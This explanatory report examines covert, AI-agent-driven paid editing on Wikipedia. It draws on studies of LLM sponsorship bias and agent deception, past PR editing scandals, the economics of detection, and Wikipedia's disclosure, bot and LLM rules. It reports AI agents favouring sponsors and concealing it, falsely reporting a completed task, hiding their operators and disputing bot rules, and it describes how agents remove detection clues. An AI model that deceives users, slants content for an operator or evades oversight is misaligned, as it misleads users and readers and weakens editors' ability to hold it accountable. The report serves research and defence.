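*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models, running 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. These rates fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and zero for OpenAI's.

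The table may have contributed little to this, since the request also included an instruction to decide on price. Giving the cheapest-flight rule without a table cut the open-weight models' rate to 2.4%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser, without naming a rule, left it at 20.1%. But a Wikipedia patroller cannot add a line to the prompt of a stranger's agent. The closest editors have come is posting text to stop TomWikiAssist, which worked only once.

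Both teams used an LLM to grade the replies, and the exact rates depend partly on which LLM does the grading. Maier and colleagues had three LLMs grade the same replies from the open-weight models. Depending on the grader, the share of replies that recommended the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, and the share that concealed a sponsorship was 5%, 33% or 34%. There is good evidence that many models favour a sponsor when nudged, but how often they conceal the sponsorship is much less certain.

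Few models refused, even when the sponsor was likely to harm the user. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. A user in serious financial trouble then asked for advice. Nine of the models recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%. In the repeat study, according to a keyword count, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Claude's result suggests that a model can decline to follow a sponsor's instruction, and that whether it does depends heavily on how the company trains it.

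An agent that edits for a client serves a different party than these assistants do. Wadi and Ma (2026) studied this difference by varying whom a shopping agent acted for. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites their work among the earlier evidence of sponsorship bias.

Agents that carry out whole tasks can also mislead people about what they have done. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks in simulated email, shopping, music and other apps, then compared each agent's reports to the user with a log of what the agent had seen and done. Each of the 477 task variants put the agent under one of six kinds of pressure, including sponsorship, in which something in the task favoured particular options. Excluding runs without a clear verdict, an LLM judge found misleading reports in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 15.0% of GPT-5.6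 Sol's, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

Those rates cover all six pressures together, and for most models the largest number of cases came from messages that claimed authority. One sponsorship case shows why a refusal isn't enough. GLM 5.3 FlashX was supposed to return an Amazon order. It rejected the sponsor's instruction, but then invented return numbers and reported success, although no return had gone through.

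Commercial steering by an LLM can also change what its audience chooses. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or an LLM agent. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored" without telling participants. When the agent actively persuaded people, the rate at which they chose sponsored books nearly tripled. *The Illusion of Choice* combined corrupted sources with system-prompt instructions for the model to reframe the evidence it retrieved. Decision accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points among people and 28 among AI agents that relied on the output. The drop among agents matters for Wikipedia because other AI systems read its articles.

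None of these experiments had an agent edit a wiki for a client, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often one would slant an article. A wiki agent might be easier to steer than a booking assistant, because the booking assistants took some account of the customer. When Maier and colleagues raised the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000, GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight more often by about 80 percentage points, but raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by 7 points at most. An encyclopedia's readers take no part in the agent's task, and its only instructions may come from the operator. But Wikipedia's neutrality rule might restrain the agent, since the rule is public and probably in models' training data. A direct test would give the same agent the same article and sources, with and without a client, and count the differences.

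### Promotional tone without a promoter

LLMs often write in a glowing tone unasked, so that tone doesn't prove that an operator set out to promote something. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used LLMs in their Wikipedia work. One, with more than 50,000 edits, had noticed that the models tend to use phrases such as "it's one of the best". He said that their text often contains "peacock terms", the editors' name for empty praise, especially when they write from scratch. Another very experienced editor found LLM text more positive overall and toned it down before using it. A third, who edits about once a month, said that others had criticised his articles as promotional.

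Only a few of the 16 interviewees mentioned the tone, and nearly all of them used ChatGPT, so the interviews cannot show how common the problem is or whether newer models have it. But the experienced editors said the models tended to write in this tone without being asked.

This makes tone weak evidence that a draft comes from a promoter. Suppose 5 of every 100 LLM drafts come from promoters, and 80% of the promoters' drafts and 40% of the others sound promotional. Reviewers would then see four promotional-sounding drafts from promoters and 38 from everyone else, and if they treated all 42 as covert advertising, they would be wrong about 90% of the time. Promoters could also tell their agents to write more neutrally. If only 20% of their drafts then sounded promotional, just one of the 39 promotional-sounding drafts would come from a promoter, so a draft that sounded promotional would be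 less likely to come from a promoter than the average draft.

Editors can remove promotional text regardless of who wrote it or why, because the neutrality rule applies to the article itself. However, they cannot trace the tone back to an operator.

### How a fine becomes an agreement

A promotional edit can also have a neutral tone. In our example, a regulator found that Norvane had failed to verify the identity of 60,000 customers. It set a fine of £6 million, then reduced it to £4.2 million because the company agreed to settle early. The Wikipedia article reports this in one sentence: "In 2024 the regulator fined Norvane £4.2 million for failing to verify the identity of 60,000 customers."

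Norvane's agent replaces it with this sentence: "In 2024 Norvane reached a negotiated agreement with the regulator on its verification procedures, and it has since strengthened its controls." The agent cites the company's annual report and a trade magazine, and its edit summary is "updated and condensed".

The two sentences give very different accounts of the same event, but the agent could defend every part of the change. It could say that there was an agreement, which the annual report describes as negotiated, and that readers who want the amount can look it up. It could also say that the new controls are recent and that it was instructed to keep the article current. People who edit for pay have long preferred small changes for similar reasons.

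| | Earlier sentence | Agent's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The regulator | Norvane |
| What happened | A fine | An agreement |
| Amount | £4.2 million | Missing |
| What Norvane did wrong | Failed to verify customers' identity | Missing |
| Scale | 60,000 customers | Missing |
| Aftermath | Not mentioned | Stronger controls |

A reader of the new version doesn't learn that Norvane broke any rule. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the phrase "negotiated agreement" is equivocation, wording that plays down a problem the agent knew about. Removing the mention of the fine is concealment, though neither change involves a false statement.

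An editor who checked the footnotes would not catch the edit, because the annual report mentions the agreement and the magazine confirms the new controls. The sentence would pass the usual test of verifiability, in which editors check only whether the sources support what the article says. To catch it, an editor has to read an independent source, in this case the regulator's decision, and check whether the article still includes its main finding. Comparing versions in the page history is quicker, but if the agent had written the whole article, there would be no earlier sentence to compare, and the editor could find the omission only by reading the regulator's decision.

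Neither check can show why the sentence changed. A volunteer who asked an LLM to shorten the article might have received the same wording. To separate the operator's goal from the model's habits, someone would need to know what the agent writes without the goal. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in this way, as a difference between two probabilities. Leaving out the terms for the user and the context, their formula is:

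influence = P(*x* | do(π)) − P(*x* | do(∅))

Here *x* is the outcome the sponsor wants, π is the commercial intervention, and do(∅) is the same system without that intervention. In Norvane's case, *x* is a softened account of a penalty and π is the company's instruction to its agent. If the agent softened the penalty in 30 of 100 runs with the instruction and 10 of 100 without it, the instruction would account for 20 of the 30 percentage points and the model's default behavior for the other 10.

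Only someone who has the agent and its prompt can run that experiment. A patroller can approximate it by comparing how one account describes fines at different companies. If the account softens the description of Norvane's fine but reports a rival's in full, the default tone of LLMs does not explain the difference. This comparison requires several similar edits, so it cannot be made for an account that has changed only one sentence about one company.

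## Covert paid editing by people and how it was exposed

An edit alone rarely shows who paid for it, as in the example of Norvane, the fictional payments company whose agent described a fine as an "agreement". Volunteers and journalists have been trying to connect edits with paying clients since at least 2006, when the market researcher Gregory Kohs founded MyWikiBiz to write inexpensive Wikipedia articles for businesses. Kohs advertised his service, and Wikipedia blocked his account a few days after he issued a press release. Later firms kept their accounts secret, some for years.

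### Edits from the office network

In 2007 Virgil Griffith published WikiScanner, a searchable database that matched anonymous Wikipedia edits to organisations. Wikipedia showed the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) of anyone who edited without logging in. Griffith compared those addresses with public records of who held them, so a reader could look up a company and see the edits made from its network.

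Most of the edits were minor or harmless. Some were embarrassing, and newspapers around the world reported on edits from the networks of ExxonMobil, Disney, the Vatican, the CIA and many others. An IP address showed only that somebody with access to the network had made the change, perhaps an employee acting on their own. The method also missed anyone careful enough to edit from an account.

Bell Pottinger, then one of Britain's largest public relations firms, used accounts to edit Wikipedia. It told reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, who were posing as representatives of the Uzbek government, that it offered "sorting" of negative information on Wikipedia, along with other "dark arts". In December 2011 the Bureau, The Independent and the blogger Tim Ireland exposed its editing. Wikipedia's volunteers then traced up to 19 accounts to the firm's offices. Ten of the accounts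 had made more than 100 edits each.

Accounts linked to the PR firm Bell Pottinger removed references to one man's drug conviction and another's arrest for bribery, and Wikipedia suspended ten of them, according to Poynter's *PR firm edited Wikipedia entries to remove negative information about clients*. Bell Pottinger admitted that its employees had used several accounts but said it had done nothing illegal. Its head of digital blamed a "confusing" editing system and pressure from clients who wanted possible libels removed quickly.

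After the exposure, Bell Pottinger's staff were editing Wikipedia again in 2016, according to press reports. They edited articles about South African people and companies while the firm worked for the Gupta business family. One employee reportedly emailed text to a Gupta account for somebody there to upload, a method that leaves no trace of the agency's network in the edit.

### Firms that sold edits in bulk

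Jordan French and Darius Fisher founded Wiki-PR in Austin, Texas, in 2010. The company found customers through aggressive email marketing and promised them a network of established Wikipedia editors and administrators. It claimed more than 12,000 clients in the advertising on its website. The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, put the number of articles Wiki-PR had created, edited or maintained at several thousand in *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (2013).

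Editors first reported suspicious accounts in 2012, and the investigation lasted almost a year. By September 2013, more than 50 people had made over 900 edits to the investigation's discussion page and listed 323 confirmed and 84 suspected sockpuppets, according to a passage quoted in Macdrifter's *The Battle to Destroy Wikipedia's Largest Sock Puppet Army* (2013). The figure usually given is lower, at more than 250 accounts. Editors believed that two independent networks had run the accounts, so some may have had nothing to do with Wiki-PR.

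Many of the articles had footnotes in common. Wiki-PR planted pieces about its clients on content farms, which produce cheap articles in bulk, and on other sites open to any contributor, then cited those pieces as sources. It used the same sites repeatedly, which helped investigators find more of its articles.

The footnotes linked the articles to each other, and customers named the company. Four of them spoke anonymously to Simon Owens, a reporter for the Daily Dot, and two more, the travel company Priceline and a client named Emad Rahim, spoke to Vice. French maintained that Wiki-PR paid hundreds of editors who were "real people and not sockpuppets". If so, many of them presumably worked at home on their own computers, and a CheckUser comparing technical traces would have found little to connect them.

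On 25 October 2013 Wikipedia's editors banned Wiki-PR along with its owners, employees and contractors. The Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter in November, and in June 2014 the Foundation changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose who they work for. By then French and Fisher had a second firm, Status Labs, founded in 2012. Former employees told The Wall Street Journal in 2019 that Status Labs had continued to edit clients' articles despite the ban. Wiki-PR's website was still advertising its services in June 2025.

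Orangemoody was closer to a protection racket. It is named after the first account that investigators identified, because the operator is unknown. The Signpost's *Massive paid editing network unearthed on the English Wikipedia* (2015) reports that the operator looked through drafts that Wikipedia's reviewers had declined, usually because the subject was not notable or the text was promotional, and picked those likely to make money. One group of accounts developed the draft. The operator then contacted the business, claimed to be an experienced Wikipedian and offered to publish the improved version for a fee. Meanwhile, "helper" accounts had made many useless edits until the software gave them more permissions. After the client paid, one helper moved the article into the encyclopedia and another marked it as reviewed, which kept it away from the volunteers who check new pages.

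Some time later, the "editor" made the client another offer, to protect the article from vandalism and deletion for a monthly fee, which was $30 in the confirmed cases. In several cases, other accounts in the network had successfully requested the deletion of whole groups of pages, and investigators suspected the operator wanted those deletions to frighten clients into paying. If clients had paid for all 254 articles that Wikipedia later deleted, the fees would have totaled about $7,600 a month.

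Scattered complaints, once put together, led to the investigation that exposed the network. People who had received demands for money, or had paid and lost their article anyway, left anonymous comments in deletion discussions, emailed Wikipedia's volunteer help service and wrote to individual administrators. The investigation started at the beginning of July 2015, according to Slate's *Wikipedia bans 318 accounts for doing clandestine brand promotion* (2015), whose headline misstates the total of 381 accounts. CheckUsers found evidence of activity from April to August but suspected that it had begun earlier.

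Two Foundation employees worked with the complainants while volunteers traced the accounts. TechCentral.ie's *Wikipedia blocks 381 user accounts for dishonest editing* (2015) reports that the Foundation concluded from the similarity of the edits that one coordinated group had made them, and puts the number of deleted articles at 210. Volunteers built a bot to block all the accounts at once, so that the people using them had no time to react. The operator got away, and the Signpost thought a less greedy one might have stayed hidden. It quoted Doc James, then newly elected to the Foundation's board, on the number of paid edits: "Currently we are simply overrun." He said that when there were fewer, volunteers could negotiate over content and references and end up with a better article.

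In April 2020, two French Wikipedia administrators with the usernames Jules* and 0x010C looked for paid editors by writing to several "e-reputation agencies" as potential customers. They asked for the price of an article about a company where one of them worked, and for examples of earlier work. Jules* then spent dozens of hours reading the page histories of the clients the agencies had named. He found many undisclosed accounts, including some that belonged to agencies the pair had never contacted.

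The Signpost's *2019 Picture of the Year, 200 French paid editing accounts blocked* (2020) reports that by 27 May French Wikipedia had blocked more than 200 accounts, which had made about 19,000 edits. Eighty probably belonged to PR firms. The other 120 were more likely run by companies' own PR departments, since each edited only about its own firm. An English Wikipedia administrator also blocked 85 accounts there, 41 of which had made at least one edit on that site.

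The agencies knew the rules well. One told the administrators that it could not remove well-sourced criticism because "moderators" would restore it, so it proposed hiding the criticism among new positive material. A patroller who watches for deletions would see nothing wrong with such an edit.

### Portland and its contractor

Portland Communications, a London PR firm, first got into trouble over its Wikipedia edits in January 2012, when the British MP Tom Watson discovered that it had been removing "wife beater", a nickname for Stella Artois, a client's beer. Editors also found that articles about a Kazakh bank had been changed from the firm's offices. Portland said that it had made the edits transparently and within Wikipedia's policies.

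In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation by Claire Wilmot alleging that Portland had gone on to use outside contractors to edit clients' articles. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Bureau dated the edits to 2016 through 2024 and attributed the edits from 2016 to 2021 to a separate firm, Web3 Consulting. Former Portland employees told the Bureau that nobody had proposed stopping and that the question was "how we could keep doing it without getting caught".

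Wilmot described a network of 26 accounts. She reported that Portland's subcontractors had buried critical reporting on Qatar before the 2022 World Cup and obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. She thought the changes to the article on AGRA, an African farming initiative backed by the Gates Foundation, were among the worst. In 2020 and 2021 the accounts deleted a section of evaluations and critiques, altered the dates of AGRA's targets and added AGRA's own publications, according to U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*. One deleted reference was to a paper by Timothy Wise of Tufts University, who had found that the initiative failed to meet its goals on hunger and farmers' incomes. U.S. Right to Know is critical of AGRA and has published Wise's writing, but anyone can check the deletions in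 the page history.

Wikipedia had already banned the 26 accounts on suspicion of paid editing, but banning an account does not undo its edits. Editors restored the AGRA research only after Wilmot's report, at least four years after its removal. In July 2021, an editor whom Wilmot did not connect with Web3 deleted another long section of criticism from the same article, and other editors restored it the same day. By then they had become suspicious of promotional changes to the page, but they did not restore the research that had been removed earlier.

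Portland denies the Bureau's allegations. A spokesperson told The Guardian that it "does not have a relationship with the firm mentioned" and that its policy is to strictly follow each platform's rules. The quoted denial is in the present tense, so it does not rule out a relationship before 2021. The firm has also said that it did not endorse editing Wikipedia, that the practice was not widespread and that its current staff do not do it. The Jerusalem Post says there is no evidence against Portland's founder, Tim Allan, who sold most of his shares in 2012 and left in 2019.

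The clients deny involvement too. AGRA confirmed to Wilmot that it had hired Portland but said it knew nothing about Web3. The Gates Foundation told Wise that it had played no part in any effort to edit the pages on AGRA.

### What gave them away

| Case | Business model | Accounts | Years active | First clue | Who followed it up | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiScanner | Various organisations, often editing about themselves | None (logged-out edits) | Up to 2007 | IP addresses | Virgil Griffith, then the press | Worldwide publicity |
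| Bell Pottinger | PR firm editing for clients | Up to 19 | Start unknown; exposed 2011, active again 2016 | Offer to undercover reporters | Journalists, a blogger, volunteers | Ten accounts blocked |
| Wiki-PR | Articles written and managed for a fee | More than 250 | 2010 to 2013; Status Labs continued | Suspicious accounts | Volunteers, the Daily Dot, Vice | Firm banned; new terms of use |
| Orangemoody | Fees to publish and "protect" declined articles | 381 | April to August 2015, perhaps earlier | Complaints about demands for money | CheckUsers, Foundation staff | Mass block; over 200 articles deleted |
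| French agencies and PR departments | Edits for clients or employers | More than 200 | Start unknown; exposed 2020 | Work samples sent to supposed customers | Two administrators | Accounts blocked; articles reviewed |
| Portland and Web3 | PR firm using contractors | 26 | 2016 to 2024 (alleged) | Former employees' accounts | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Deleted research restored |

In most of these cases, people revealed which firm was responsible. The information came from Wiki-PR's customers, Portland's former staff and the businesses that Orangemoody had pressured for money. Bell Pottinger and the French agencies disclosed their own work to people they believed were customers. In 2019 an advertising agency itself announced that it had placed photographs of The North Face's clothing in Wikipedia articles to make them rank higher in Google's results. Only WikiScanner linked edits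 to organisations without such disclosures, and the people it identified had not tried to hide.

Wikipedia's own records were still essential, because without them there would have been only an accusation. Wilmot told Mantzarlis (2026), in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, that the records gave her a "huge body of evidence that could corroborate what my sources were saying". Wikipedia's editors also relied on repeated habits, using Wiki-PR's favourite websites to find its articles. But such habits show only that one operator runs several accounts, so a volunteer may still not know who the client is.

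After some of their accounts were exposed and blocked, firms also tended to have clients or contractors make the edits instead. Bell Pottinger's accounts were traced to its own offices in 2011, and five years later it was reportedly sending text to a client to upload. Portland edited from its own offices before 2012 and, if the Bureau is right, through contractors from 2016.

These are only the operations that somebody discovered. Mantzarlis reports that Wikipedia has identified almost 28,000 operators of multiple deceptive accounts. That number includes people with no commercial motive and, like the count of known AI agents, excludes anyone who went undetected. Wilmot has warned that the network she found is probably a small part of what powerful institutions do.

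Her employer has nevertheless objected to people who took the story as proof that Wikipedia is easily corrupted. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* argues that the investigation showed how difficult covert editing is. Both views can be right, because an editor who adds a false claim has to give a source that other editors can check, but needs no source to remove a true claim. On the AGRA page, the removals lasted for years.

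The known cases probably also overrepresent large operations, because more people know about a large operation than a small one. If everyone who knows about a scheme has a 1% chance each year of telling a reporter or an administrator, the chance that at least one of five people talks within two years is about 10%. For 50 people over ten years, it is more than 99%. A small agency with two discreet clients could go undetected for a long time, and AI agents let a large operation run with as few people as a small one.

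### When covert editing pays

An operator who thinks only about money will take a job when the fee exceeds the cost of the edits plus the expected loss from exposure:

*F* > *C* + *p* × *L*

Here *F* is the fee, *C* is the cost of making the edits, *p* is the chance that the job exposes the operator, and *L* is the harm exposure would do through lost business, legal trouble and wasted work. For a company that edits its own article, *F* is what the better article is worth to it.

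Real fees vary widely. Orangemoody charged $30 a month for its protection, while the financier Jeffrey Epstein argued by email over "a 10k fee per month" for work on his image that included edits to Wikipedia, according to The Signpost (2026). The other terms are harder to observe, and nobody can estimate *p* from exposed cases alone, so the numbers that follow are invented.

An agency charges £3,000 to make a client's article more favourable. It pays a human contractor £1,500 to find sources, build up an account's history and argue on the talk page. The chance of exposure is 2% and exposure would cost the agency £50,000, so the expected loss is £1,000. The job's expected cost is therefore £2,500, which leaves an expected profit of £500. The agency then gives the same work to an AI agent, which costs £50, including a quick check by an employee. Everything else stays the same.

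| | Human contractor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Cost of the edits | £1,500 | £50 |
| Expected loss from exposure | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Profit | £500 | £1,950 |
| Lowest fee at which the job breaks even | £2,500 | £1,050 |
| Chance of exposure at which profit disappears | 3% | 5.9% |

The profit nearly quadruples, but the drop in the lowest fee worth accepting matters more to Wikipedia. The agency would now take on a restaurant or a minor author who would pay £1,200 for a flattering article, which it would not have done before. To make the original £3,000 job unprofitable, volunteers would have to expose about 6% of such jobs instead of 3%, and they would have more of them to check.

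When the agency used a contractor, labour made up 60% of the costs it had to recover from the client. That expense deterred many customers, though Wikipedia had no part in setting it. Once the AI agent has removed the labour cost, nearly all the remaining deterrence comes from the risk of exposure.

The risk of bad publicity matters little to an operator without a reputation. Portland could lose its good name and large clients, whereas the person behind Orangemoody lost some accounts and the income from them. If exposure would cost an anonymous operator only £2,000, the expected loss at a 2% chance is £40. To expect a profit, the operator would need a fee of more than £1,540 with a human contractor, but only more than £90 with an agent. The largest growth in covert editing might therefore come from small, unknown operators.

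Suppose the agency takes 100 jobs, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. It then has an 87% chance of exposure, but can lose its £50,000 reputation only once, so the expected loss per job falls from £1,000 to about £434. This gives the agency a reason to take as many jobs as possible. Under these assumptions, editing at scale becomes unprofitable if exposing one job leads editors to the other 99 and every client gets a refund. The refunds add about £2,600 to the expected cost of each job, bringing the total to nearly £3,090 when an agent does the editing, which is more than the fee. Clients of a secret service may not get their money back so reliably, however, and an operator may disappear before they ask.

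### Which clues an agent removes

An agency that runs agents needs far fewer employees who know what it is doing, so fewer people could expose it. Portland's former employees could describe what the firm had done because they had worked there. An agent can also reveal its operator, as TomWikiAssist did when an administrator questioned it, but an operator with something to hide could instruct it not to answer. The operator also would not have to worry about the agent leaving the company and talking to a journalist.

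The office network is no longer much of a clue either, because an agent can work from a rented server or through a connection that hides its location, as HermeneuticMind's edits did. Even the server logs of DseWiki, the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, pointed mainly to a cloud service with many customers.

Tired people copy and paste text, reuse edit summaries and return to the same lenient websites for sources. An agent can write new text for each edit and keep searching for new sources, which would weaken the kind of evidence that connected Wiki-PR's articles. But agents may still repeat themselves. Investigators found more of the OpenAI agents by searching for repeated phrases. Agents that promote the same company may also keep citing the same few favourable articles, because only so many exist.

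A paid edit benefits someone, whether a person or an AI agent makes it. An editor can start by looking at who benefits, as the French administrators did when they started from the agencies' clients and traced the accounts.

An agency that sells edits also still needs customers, so it has to advertise, quote prices and send invoices. Administrators could pose as buyers of AI editing as easily as they did in 2020, and a disappointed client can still complain. A company that runs the agent itself leaves no such payment trail. Norvane would need one employee and an ordinary subscription to an AI service, so there would be no agency to approach and no contractor to fall out with. Company PR departments probably ran 120 of the accounts that French Wikipedia blocked, so in-house editing was common even when a person had to do the typing.

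The page history also remains, and an editor cannot ordinarily erase it. After reading Wilmot's report, Wise searched the history of the AGRA article and found the July 2021 deletion, which Wilmot had not linked to the network. He could see which criticisms had been removed and when they were restored, but he could not identify the editor. When he asked AGRA, a spokesperson replied that it could not account for every edit to a public page.

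## Rules on disclosure, registration and AI-written text

Timothy Wise could read the text deleted from the AGRA article, but he could not find out who had deleted it or whether anyone had paid them. Several of Wikipedia's rules require editors to supply that information. The March 2026 ban on LLM-written articles instead restricts the text itself.

### Conflicts of interest

English Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline strongly discourages people from editing an article if they have a close outside relationship to its subject, such as an employee, owner, relative or rival. They should instead declare the relationship and propose changes on the talk page, using a template that puts each request in a queue for volunteers. If they want a new article, they should submit a draft for review. They may still make minor fixes themselves, such as correcting spelling or removing obvious vandalism.

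Disclosure is valuable because it shows reviewers which edits most need a careful reading, without anyone having to detect them. If Norvane, the fictional payments company, followed the guideline, its agent would post a request to replace the sentence about the £4.2 million fine with one about a "negotiated agreement", and disclose that it was working for the company. The volunteer reviewing the request would know who wanted the change, and would probably keep the fine and perhaps add a clause about the company's new controls. When the agent saves the same edit directly, patrollers see one line with the summary "updated and condensed".

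Volunteers still have to answer the requests. Suppose they can answer 20 a day and companies send 15. If agents make asking so easy that companies send 40, the backlog grows by 600 a month, even though every company is following the guideline. Long waits then give companies a reason to edit the article themselves.

Volunteers enforce the guideline, mostly through the conflict-of-interest noticeboard, and administrators can block people who keep ignoring it. An editor who finds a suspect's employer on a networking site can't post it without breaking the rule against revealing identities, so such evidence goes by email to a private queue that trusted volunteers read. Wikipedia's administrators' newsletter for May 2026 reports a recent motion under which people blocked through this queue now appeal on Wikipedia itself by default, using the normal process.

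An agent has no employer or relatives, so any conflict of interest belongs to its operator. That conflict may appear only in a system prompt or in the name on a subscription. The employee who told Norvane's agent to keep the article "accurate, current and well sourced" may never have opened Wikipedia's editing page, where a person might come across the rules. Even if the agent reads the conflict-of-interest guideline while it works, it may not conclude that the guideline applies to its own instructions.

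### Paid contributions

The duty to disclose payment is stricter. The Wikimedia Foundation added it to its terms of use in June 2014, after the Wiki-PR affair. Anyone who receives or expects compensation for a contribution must disclose their employer, client and affiliation. They can do this on their user page, on the article's talk page or in the edit summary. Since 2023, people who advertise editing services on other websites must also list their Wikipedia accounts in the advertisement. A project can adopt its own version of the rule. Wikimedia Commons, which hosts images and other media, chose not to require disclosure.

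The terms of use allow paid editing if the editor discloses it. On English Wikipedia, paid editors who have disclosed should still propose changes on the talk page, because the conflict-of-interest guideline also applies. Volunteers do most of the enforcement by blocking accounts, and the Foundation can also send a lawyer's letter or ban an editor from all its sites.

On the most natural reading, the duty to disclose falls on the operator, because the operator is the one being paid. An employee who runs an agent during working hours earns a salary, and an agency that runs one for a client earns a fee. If Norvane hired an agency and the agency used an agent, the disclosure would name the agency and Norvane. The fee that Norvane or the agency pays to an AI company is not compensation for editing, so nothing in this rule requires them to reveal that software made the edits. Bot approval requires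 the operator to disclose the software but not who benefits, so a reviewer learns both facts only if the operator complies with both rules.

The rule also has some use against people who break it. An editor might lose an argument about whether "negotiated agreement" fairly summarizes a fine, since the annual report supports the phrase. But if the editor can show that Norvane paid for the sentence and that the account's operator hid this, an administrator can block the account without settling the wording.

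Some conflicts of interest involve no money. An unpaid volunteer for a charity may care as much about its article as a paid press officer does, but has no employer or client to disclose. Only the conflict-of-interest guideline covers such editors, and its wording is softer than that of the disclosure rule for paid editors.

### Bot approval

The volunteers who wrote the rules on automated accounts had in mind programs that repeat a single task. Under the 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator files a public request describing exactly what the program will do, how fast it will run and whether a person will supervise it. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of technically skilled volunteers, normally allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and fixes any mistakes, other editors comment, and the group approves or declines the task.

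An approved bot has its own account, with a name that shows it is automated and a user page that identifies its operator. The operator remains responsible for every edit the bot makes. A completely new task usually needs a new request. The group can revoke an approval, and any administrator can block an automated account that was never approved. The editor Headbomb compares approval to a driving licence, which even a good driver needs and which can be taken away for bad driving.

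The policy is cautious because bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can cause severe disruption. Only the first reason concerns speed, but an unapproved bot is easy to notice because of its speed. At the customary limit of 20 edits a minute, a bot can make 1,200 edits in an hour, which would take 400 days for an agent that saves three edits a day.

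English Wikipedia's bot policy treats a program as a bot if nobody needs to make further decisions after launching it, however slowly it works. *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that TomWikiAssist, the agent that English Wikipedia blocked in March 2026, argued that the policy did not apply to it because an AI agent is something more than a bot. The policy's definition doesn't support that argument. If a tool leaves each decision to its user, this is assisted editing under the policy, and it generally needs no approval unless it is fast enough to resemble a bot's work. A company could therefore have an employee click "publish" on each of its agent's edits and argue that no bot was involved. The Bot Approvals Group decides doubtful cases, but only if someone raises them.

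An honest operator who applied would still face the policy's rule that unsupervised bots should not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and punctuation. A bot can get an exception if its operator shows that it will make no mistakes, or if the community accepts a certain rate of mistakes, as it has for programs that undo vandalism. An agent that chooses its own topics and writes its own paragraphs can hardly meet the first condition, and editors have shown little sign of accepting mistakes from such agents.

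A trial would also reveal less about an agent than about an ordinary bot. A bot that changes one category name to another does the same thing on its thousandth page as on its tenth. If an agent slants one edit in 50, a trial of 50 edits has a 36% chance of containing no slanted edit. The operator could also give the agent neutral work during the trial and later have it edit a client's article. The company that supplies the underlying model may also replace it after the approval, which may change how the agent writes even if the operator changes nothing.

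Approval would make a promotional agent's edits harder to catch. The list of recent changes hides approved bots' edits by default so that thousands of routine fixes don't bury everything else. That is sensible for a bot that renames categories, but patrollers using the default list would not see an approved agent's new paragraph about Norvane.

Another part of the policy, which suits agents rather well, requires operators to deal with questions about a bot themselves and advises them not to reply from the bot's account. If TomWikiAssist's operator had followed this rule, editors would have argued with a person instead of having to read an agent's complaint about their conduct.

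In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation invoked the bot approval process against the agents that it believes OpenAI ran. Bot Mutiny quotes the Foundation's statement that "none of those approvals were sought". The sandbox tests are a less clear breach than the quotation suggests, because English Wikipedia's policy lets operators make a very small number of test edits in sandboxes without approval. But that allowance is for people trying out a bot, which OpenAI was probably not doing.

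### The ban on LLM-written text

English Wikipedia relied for several years on its general rules about sources, neutrality and copyright to deal with LLM text. Its first guideline on LLM text took effect on 24 November 2025, according to Willison (2025), after a request for comment (a structured public discussion) that began in October. The guideline's only instruction was not to use LLMs "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for machine-written text, called the guideline "intentionally very spartan" in *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*.

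The rule covered only new articles. Someone who had a chatbot write new sections for an existing article did not break it, though other rules might still apply. Editors could already get unreviewed LLM-written pages deleted quickly, and strike out or collapse talk-page comments that an LLM had obviously written.

Many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. By December 2025 they were discussing how to replace it. The editor Kowal2701 drafted a stronger version, and Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, proposed it to the community. Lebleu told 404 Media that editors had been divided but that "the mood was shifting", according to Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*. Workload was one reason. 404 Media's *Wikipedia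 Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the explanation that more and more reports to administrators were about LLMs and that "editors were being overwhelmed".

The new guideline took effect on 20 March 2026. Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2, other reports give 44 to 2, and Adair writes only that more than 40 editors took part. The difference matters little because the volunteer who closes such a discussion weighs the arguments rather than just counting votes. In *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) call the outcome a "SNOW-like consensus", Wikipedia slang for a result so lopsided that further debate would be pointless.

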